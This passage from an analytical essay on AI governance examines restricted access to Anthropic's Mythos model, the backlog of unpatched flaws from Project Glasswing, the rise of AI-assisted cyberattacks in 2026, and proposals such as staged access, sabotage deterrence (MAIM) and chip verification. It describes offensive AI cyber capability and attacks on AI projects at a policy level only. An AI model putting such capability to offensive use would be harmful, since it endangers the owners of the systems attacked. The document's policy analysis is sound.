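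The suspension affected some defenders more than others. About 200 organisations had been using Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The American firms Dragos and Cisco kept their access, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

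OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, faced similar pressure. Also on 26 June, it said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared the partners' details with the government. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) attributes the government's approach to concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse such models.

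In the earlier calculation with ten actors, a staggered release reduced the risk most when the riskiest actor came last. Nationality may identify that actor reasonably well if the main danger is a rival state's intelligence service. But it is a poor way to separate careful users from reckless ones, since restricting access by nationality shut out an agency whose job is to defend European networks. The current arrangement comes closer to sorting users by purpose. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Gangwar (2026) confirms in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that only authorised organisations receive it.

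### What defenders repaired

Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Most partners did not publish comparable figures for repairs.

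The record is clearer for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. By the May update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic (2026) has since published a running count of flaws of every severity, including those found by its other models.

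| Stage | Flaws by 2 November |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, most of them unchecked | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws, and fewer than 2% of all those the models had found. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the usual outside review, so some of the unpatched reports are false alarms. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without announcing it. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and many victims of WannaCry had not installed a patch that was already available.

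In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Glasswing's figures on behalf of a security company when the project was almost five months old. At that point, Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 92% as serious and the maintainers 51%. Over the next two months or so, the number of flaws reported to maintainers roughly doubled while the number patched rose by only half, so the backlog kept growing.

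Organisations that own their code can patch it faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos and already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as all the known open-source patches in Anthropic's count, although the two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty. A shortage of people to check and repair flaws seems to have limited defenders more than a lack of access to Mythos did. A longer head start would have helped volunteer maintainers only if they had also had more staff or better tools for writing patches.

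The unrepaired flaws are also a danger. Anthropic publishes only coded fingerprints of them, which let outsiders check its later disclosures without learning how to attack anything. But if somebody stole the full list, attackers could gain thousands of usable flaws at once, much as they gained the NSA's tools from the Shadow Brokers. Attackers may also find some of the flaws themselves. Garrity found 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers do sometimes find the same flaws.

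### How far ahead was Mythos?

The value of a head start depends on how much better the restricted model is than those that attackers can already use. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier says Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic cites an industry convention that gives maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. That is a good reason for temporary secrecy, but it leaves outsiders relying on Anthropic's word.

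*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), an outside research group's review of the public evidence, supports part of Schneier's criticism. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend among leading models, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This fits Anthropic's discovery that weaker models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that the gain in finding flaws is real, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

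If Epoch AI is right, the restriction may have done more good by keeping Mythos from attackers than by giving it to defenders. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, and weaker models can help with both. Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos stood out for producing them. Exploits also help defenders by showing which flaws are urgent, but that benefit is smaller.

The level that Anthropic restricted in April was seven months ahead of trend, so other leading developers would reach it by about November if they kept to the trend. On 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw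 for them to find. Models can therefore now exceed the level that Anthropic restricted in April.

### The rise in attacks during the autumn

British officials at first saw more software flaws being fixed but no matching rise in attacks exploiting them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, nevertheless expected attacks to increase sharply.

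Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined automated hacking tools, which security testers had built for defensive use, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The best-known tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. These tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but so far they are easy to detect.

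The two reports are compatible because the attackers were finding forgotten passwords and unprotected systems that nobody had bothered to look for, not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. So even if maintainers had repaired every flaw that Mythos found, most of these attacks would probably still have succeeded. Restricting Mythos also could not have stopped people from using open models, and resellers can weaken restrictions on the models that companies control.

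Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate those from the rest. Reports can also rise faster than attacks, because one intrusion at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

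In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting such infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The FBI's warning suggests that two years may be too long to wait before preparing. It does not mean that the attacks the NCSC fears have already succeeded, since infrastructure can be targeted without being disrupted.

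### When access does not supply the skill

The evidence from biology differs in part from the evidence on hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. One likely explanation is that written advice does not give a beginner manual skill or practice with the equipment, whereas a hacking tool can carry out an attack itself.

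The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. If AI help doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models tested are also more than a year old. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was better than specialised software at predicting how changes to a harmless virus would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Partly for that reason, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model when it came out. An expert who already has a laboratory might gain much more from a model like Mythos 5 than the novices in the trial did from the older models.

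### What follows from a year without a comparison group

We cannot know how many attacks there would have been in 2026 if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April. Attacks rose in the autumn despite the restriction, but they might have risen sooner or further without it. There were fewer attacks before September, but we cannot credit the restriction for that either, because attackers may still have been learning to use their new tools. Rival models, open models and automated hacking tools were all improving at the same time, so the timing of the rise does not show which of them caused it.

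Any effect of the June suspension on attacks would have been very hard to see. It lasted less than three weeks, attackers had other models, and Fable's classifiers were already blocking most hacking requests. This limits its value as a natural experiment, even though the government removed the model from all its users for reasons unrelated to most attackers' plans.

A developer could learn more by choosing at random which software to scan first. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. If it had scanned a random half of them in April and the rest in October, researchers could have compared how often attackers exploited each half between those months. This would measure the benefit of early repairs, but not what would have happened if attackers had also had Mythos.

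Attackers need access, skill and a motive, and even a reliable count of attacks would not show whether AI had made existing attackers more productive or given more people the skill to attack. Suppose 10,000 people want to extort money from hospitals, but only 200 have the skill. A model that makes those 200 five times as productive adds as much crime as 800 new attackers would. A model that lets a tenth of the unskilled people attack adds 980 attackers. The two increases would look similar in a regulator's statistics, but the police would have 200 culprits to find in the first case and 1,180 in the second. The NCSC's remark that the tools offer typical attackers no new capability fits the first case better.

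### Crime and conflict between states

None of this evidence shows that AI has made war between states more likely. A criminal who steals patient records does not directly give one government a reason to attack another. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale of hostile actors' operations but not fundamentally change their goals. States do use AI against one another. Futurescot quotes Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, as saying that AI is being "weaponised often just below the threshold of traditional warfare". Nuclear rivals have long engaged in similar limited conflict without a major war.

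Crime could still contribute to conflict by making attacks harder to attribute. The FBI found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. If every suspect is equally likely to use the same tool, finding it on a victim's computer doesn't help investigators identify the attacker. During a crisis, a government might mistake an extortion attempt for the opening of a war. American officials briefly feared that a war was starting when teenagers broke into their systems in 1998.

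The access decisions bear more directly on stability between states. The US government used export controls to try to protect its lead in AI from rivals, a far milder measure than preventive war. A lead of a few months also leaves little time to plan anything more drastic. But when ENISA lost access, other governments, including friendly ones, saw that Washington could cut off their defenders overnight. That gives them a reason to develop strong models of their own, which may encourage a race even among states that don't intend to attack each other.

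## How widely should access to frontier AI be distributed?

The export controls of June 2026 determined who could use two of Anthropic's models, but not who had the computers to run such models or the skill to use them well. People need all three to benefit from frontier AI, but most proposals about access would distribute only the model.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Publishing a model therefore empowers everyone at the same time, but those with more chips gain more. If each running copy needs ten chips, a government with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 copies, while a town council with ten chips can run one.

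### Release to everyone

People who favour open release tend to fear concentrated power more than misuse. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was then releasing its best models openly, argued in a 2024 essay that open models would stop a few companies from controlling AI. He expected large institutions, which can run more copies of a model, to keep small-scale criminals in check, and he thought rival states would steal closed models anyway.

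The first two arguments for open release depend on different assumptions about who gains most. Open models disperse power only if small users gain nearly as much as large ones, but they protect the public from criminals only if large defenders gain more. The case for open release also depends on whether large institutions use any advantage only against criminals.

A developer cannot take back an open release. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that spreading AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of open release can reply that others will soon build similar models, so withholding a model delays the benefits without preventing the harm. That is a good reply when defenders can repair weaknesses quickly, but if a single user could do irreversible damage, even a few months' delay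 is valuable.

### Defenders first

Supporters of staged access want to use the months before everyone else catches up. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and Helen Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer has the same purpose. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, too, defenders did best when they got a new tool first.

However, someone has to choose which defenders get access, and a chosen bank gains an advantage over its competitors as well as over thieves. Developers can reduce this unfairness by letting anyone with a defensive purpose apply. They can also supply the computing power, since a restricted model runs on the developer's machines. A volunteer with a laptop could then run as many copies as a bank, which might make the gains more equal than open release would.

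This helps only if defenders adapt during their head start. The backlog of unrepaired flaws in 2026 suggests that many will not unless they get help with repairs as well as access to the model.

### A few trusted holders

A stricter approach permanently limits dangerous capabilities to a few actors. Its supporters often borrow from nuclear nonproliferation, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies. Their methods include controlling the chip supply, protecting models from theft and building in safeguards against misuse. The argument is strongest for weapons whose use cannot be deterred, such as the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines.

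Barnett thinks even a few holders may be too many for the most dangerous models, because a state could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. So he wants governments to keep the option of preventing the training of such models. They would gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and ban training runs above a set amount of computation.

Better training methods would gradually undermine such a ban. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and nothing else changes, 100 chips would be enough in a little over six years at the slower rate and in about 20 months at the faster one. Barnett proposes restricting research that improves AI's general abilities, perhaps by interviewing researchers regularly. That might work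 for a while, but it would greatly limit scientific freedom.

Restricting access to frontier AI also leaves those who have it very powerful. Several holders in different countries could check one another, but each would be another possible source of a leak. Restriction makes most sense where nobody can reliably identify or deter attackers. Otherwise, ordinary policing may prevent attacks while burdening everyone else less.

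### A lead for one state or coalition

Some people want democracies to stay ahead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes that democracies can turn superior AI into a "durable advantage" and avoid being conquered or undermined by autocracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the free world must prevail.

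*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, where AGI means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone can dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

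In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

The illustration leaves out the risks that racing creates. Suppose each racer imposes an expected loss of h on both sides, because hasty development makes accidents and loss of control more likely. Racing alone is then worth 4 − h, so mutual restraint can last if h is above 1. But if h is below 2, a side that expects its rival to race still does best to race. When h is between 1 and 2, the two sides are therefore in much the same position as the armed groups in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. By that model's condition, restraint survives uncertainty about the other side only if h is above 1.5.

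How rivals see each other matters a great deal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but worry that American policy could provoke it into doing so.

The most serious objection to keeping a lead is that rivals may attack before the leader becomes unbeatable. Aschenbrenner answers that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries shared benefits and a guarantee of noninterference if they accept limits on the spread of AI. He hopes this would avoid last-ditch sabotage. But the offer would come just as rivals were losing any means of enforcing a deal, which is the commitment problem again.

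### The fear of a decisive strategic advantage

Rivals most fear a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

A small lead might grow into a large one if AI took over AI research. If AI ability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. The leader might then build weapons that could find a rival's missile submarines, or defences that could stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

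There are good reasons to doubt this would work. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had designed them. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a large nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable (*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*). To have a 90% chance of stopping all of 300 warheads, an attacker would need to reduce each one's chance of getting through to about 1 in 2,850. Spies might also steal the leader's model and close the gap.

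A false belief that one state will soon gain a decisive advantage could cause a war. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and tests of those capabilities are imprecise. Two states may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and each may expect to win.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, try to turn this fear into a source of stability. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their plan combines deterrence between major states, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and efforts to keep the United States competitive.

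"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the deterrence part of its plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose one state sees that a rival is about to hand all its AI research over to AI systems. The first state objects, then covertly sabotages the project. If that fails, it escalates to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Because the rival expects this, it avoids the most threatening kinds of research or accepts inspections. Ideally, the threat of sabotage would then make the major powers advance slowly and gain power at nearly the same time.

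States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied action against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's. Large data centres are also easy to find and hard to protect. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. This makes it deterrence by denial. They call the sabotage "preemption", but by Levy's distinction it is closer to prevention.

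Critics of MAIM doubt that states would know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Nobody knows, for example, how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. If it took only weeks, MAIM would probably fail.

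The threatened sabotage may also be too weak. MIRI, a research institute that favours much tighter limits on AI, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer can restore an earlier copy of a model and start again. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state that stops its own project loses it just as surely as if it had been sabotaged, so the state has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is still useful if it slows a dangerous project, makes it more expensive or exposes the state's intentions. That is plausible, but a threat that only slows a rival is a weaker basis for peace than one that deters it from trying.

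The saboteur also risks a wider war. In 2018 the American government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives the whole sequence a probability of about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is plausible.

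MAIM also conflicts with nonproliferation. Deterrence works better if states can observe and disrupt one another's AI projects, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But criminals can exploit the same security weaknesses, and every state that steals a model to keep up creates another copy that may leak.

### Does sabotage work with more than two rivals?

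Most of this debate assumes only two rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether states race or pause, justifies the assumption on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in a few places. That is reasonable if we count only the states that could build superintelligence, but many more states could sabotage it.

Suppose every state tries to sabotage any threatening project, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. Suppose also that each state has a 5% chance per year of attacking any given rival by mistake.

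| States | Chance that a threatening project escapes sabotage | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | 6% | 64% |

When more states can attack AI projects, they are more likely to stop a threatening project but also more likely to attack a harmless one. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most fearful state decides for everyone. Threatening projects may still survive more often than this suggests, because each state would prefer that another take the risk of attacking. And if two leading states disable each other's projects, a third may take the lead.

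Attribution matters more here too. Sabotage can stop a project anonymously, but a victim with four suspects may retaliate against the wrong one.

Weaker powers pose a different problem, since a state with no important AI project has nothing comparable to lose if others sabotage it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They attribute this danger to superintelligence itself and think MAIM would reduce it. But threats between the two leading powers would not restrain such a state, so under MAIM it would need some other reason to wait, such as a share in the benefits.

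### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. It could make public promises, since breaking them would damage its reputation. But the reward for breaking them might be enormous, and a later government might have different goals. A stronger commitment would make an attack difficult or impossible. For instance, the United States could build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and show rivals that they do refuse.

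The reassurance need not be complete, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Such doubts can make the rival much less willing to fight. In Powell's model of permanent destruction in war, a patient state that has an even chance of winning today and expects to have none later fights now if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. If it gives each of the three possibilities above a 50% chance, its expected loss is only an eighth as large, and it fights only if war would destroy less than about 6%.

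Other researchers want to make it less dangerous to fall behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making AI systems and the industries behind them more resilient, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience follows the logic of a second-strike capability, since a state that can survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack early, even if it does not trust the rival's promises.

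### Shared access with verified limits

States could also advance together by agreement. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose putting a small security processor beside each powerful AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove what kind of work the chip had done without revealing the details, or block work that broke agreed rules. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would run only if both processors allowed it.

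Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead, perhaps by capping the computation used for training, requiring states to share their leading models or giving each bloc a veto over the others' chips. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader advance but bars it from developing certain threats, such as a defence that would make other states' nuclear forces useless. The second restricts the leader less, but nobody can list every dangerous invention in advance, and by the time one appeared, the others might be too weak to object.

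Inspectors would find violations that involve many chips more easily than those that involve few. If they closely examined one in every thousand chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. That makes a large secret training run risky. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a model, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

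NIPP, an American defence think tank, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability that states cannot count and cap like missiles. Supporters of verification can answer that they would count chips, most of which are now in a few large data centres. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also proposes objective benchmarks that would verify compliance without exposing technical details. Counting chips seems more promising than testing abilities, because current tests are imprecise. But equal numbers of chips would not guarantee equal gains, because one state might use them far more efficiently. Verified limits depend on keeping gains roughly equal and on catching any state that is cheating before it pulls ahead.

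### Stability, fairness and liberty

A stable distribution of access may be unfair. An agreement between the United States and China could keep the peace while leaving every other country dependent on them. Hatz reports the same criticism of "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a club whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to outsiders.

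Unfairness can also make an agreement unstable. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats states unequally, but it came later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Its success suggests that an agreement can last without being fair to everyone if the states able to wreck it benefit enough.

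Access rules affect liberty as well as stability. Open release gives individuals the most freedom to use and study AI, even if it proves dangerous. Interviews with researchers or remote controls on chips might be worth the loss of freedom if they prevented a catastrophe. But governments could also use them against political opponents, so greater stability alone doesn't justify them.

### Why one rule may not suit every capability

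| | Finding software flaws | Designing pathogens | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users need besides the model | Often little, since tools can carry out attacks | A laboratory and practical skill | Many chips |
| How fast defenders can adapt | Patches take weeks, and installing them often takes longer | Vaccines take months or years to develop and distribute | A rival can do little except catch up or slow the leader |
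| Who can be identified | Some attackers, often after months | Perhaps nobody until the disease has spread | Owners of large data centres, though not always what they are doing |
| Main danger of a head start | Unfair advantage for the chosen users | Accidents or misuse by the few holders | Preventive action by rivals |
| Access rule that seems to fit best | Defenders first, then everyone | A few vetted users | Limits that rival states can verify |

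Wide access to tools that find software flaws is reasonable after a delay, because defenders can use the same tools to fix flaws in their own systems. The delay should depend on how quickly defenders fix those flaws, not on how long the developer can stay ahead.

Equal access to frontier AI doesn't give equal protection against pathogens. One person could release a disease in a day, while billions of people would need a vaccine. The need for laboratory skill provides some protection, but trained biologists already have that skill. Governments can control the equipment instead of the model. Aarne and Petrie suggest hardware in DNA synthesis machines that would block dangerous sequences, which would help even if a model leaked.

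Access is hardest to decide for models that can automate AI research. Releasing such a model openly would most help whoever owns the most chips, so it could widen the gap between states. Giving it to defenders first makes little sense, because there is no separate group of defenders. Restricting it to one state would make others fear that state will gain a decisive advantage. The remaining options are verified limits and shared control, but the tools for both are immature.

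Developers cannot always apply a different rule to each capability, because one general model may have all three. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can screen requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once it publishes the parameters, the most permissive rule applies to every capability. Even on the developer's own computers, automated research may be difficult to separate from ordinary programming because, as MIRI points out, a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at building AI.
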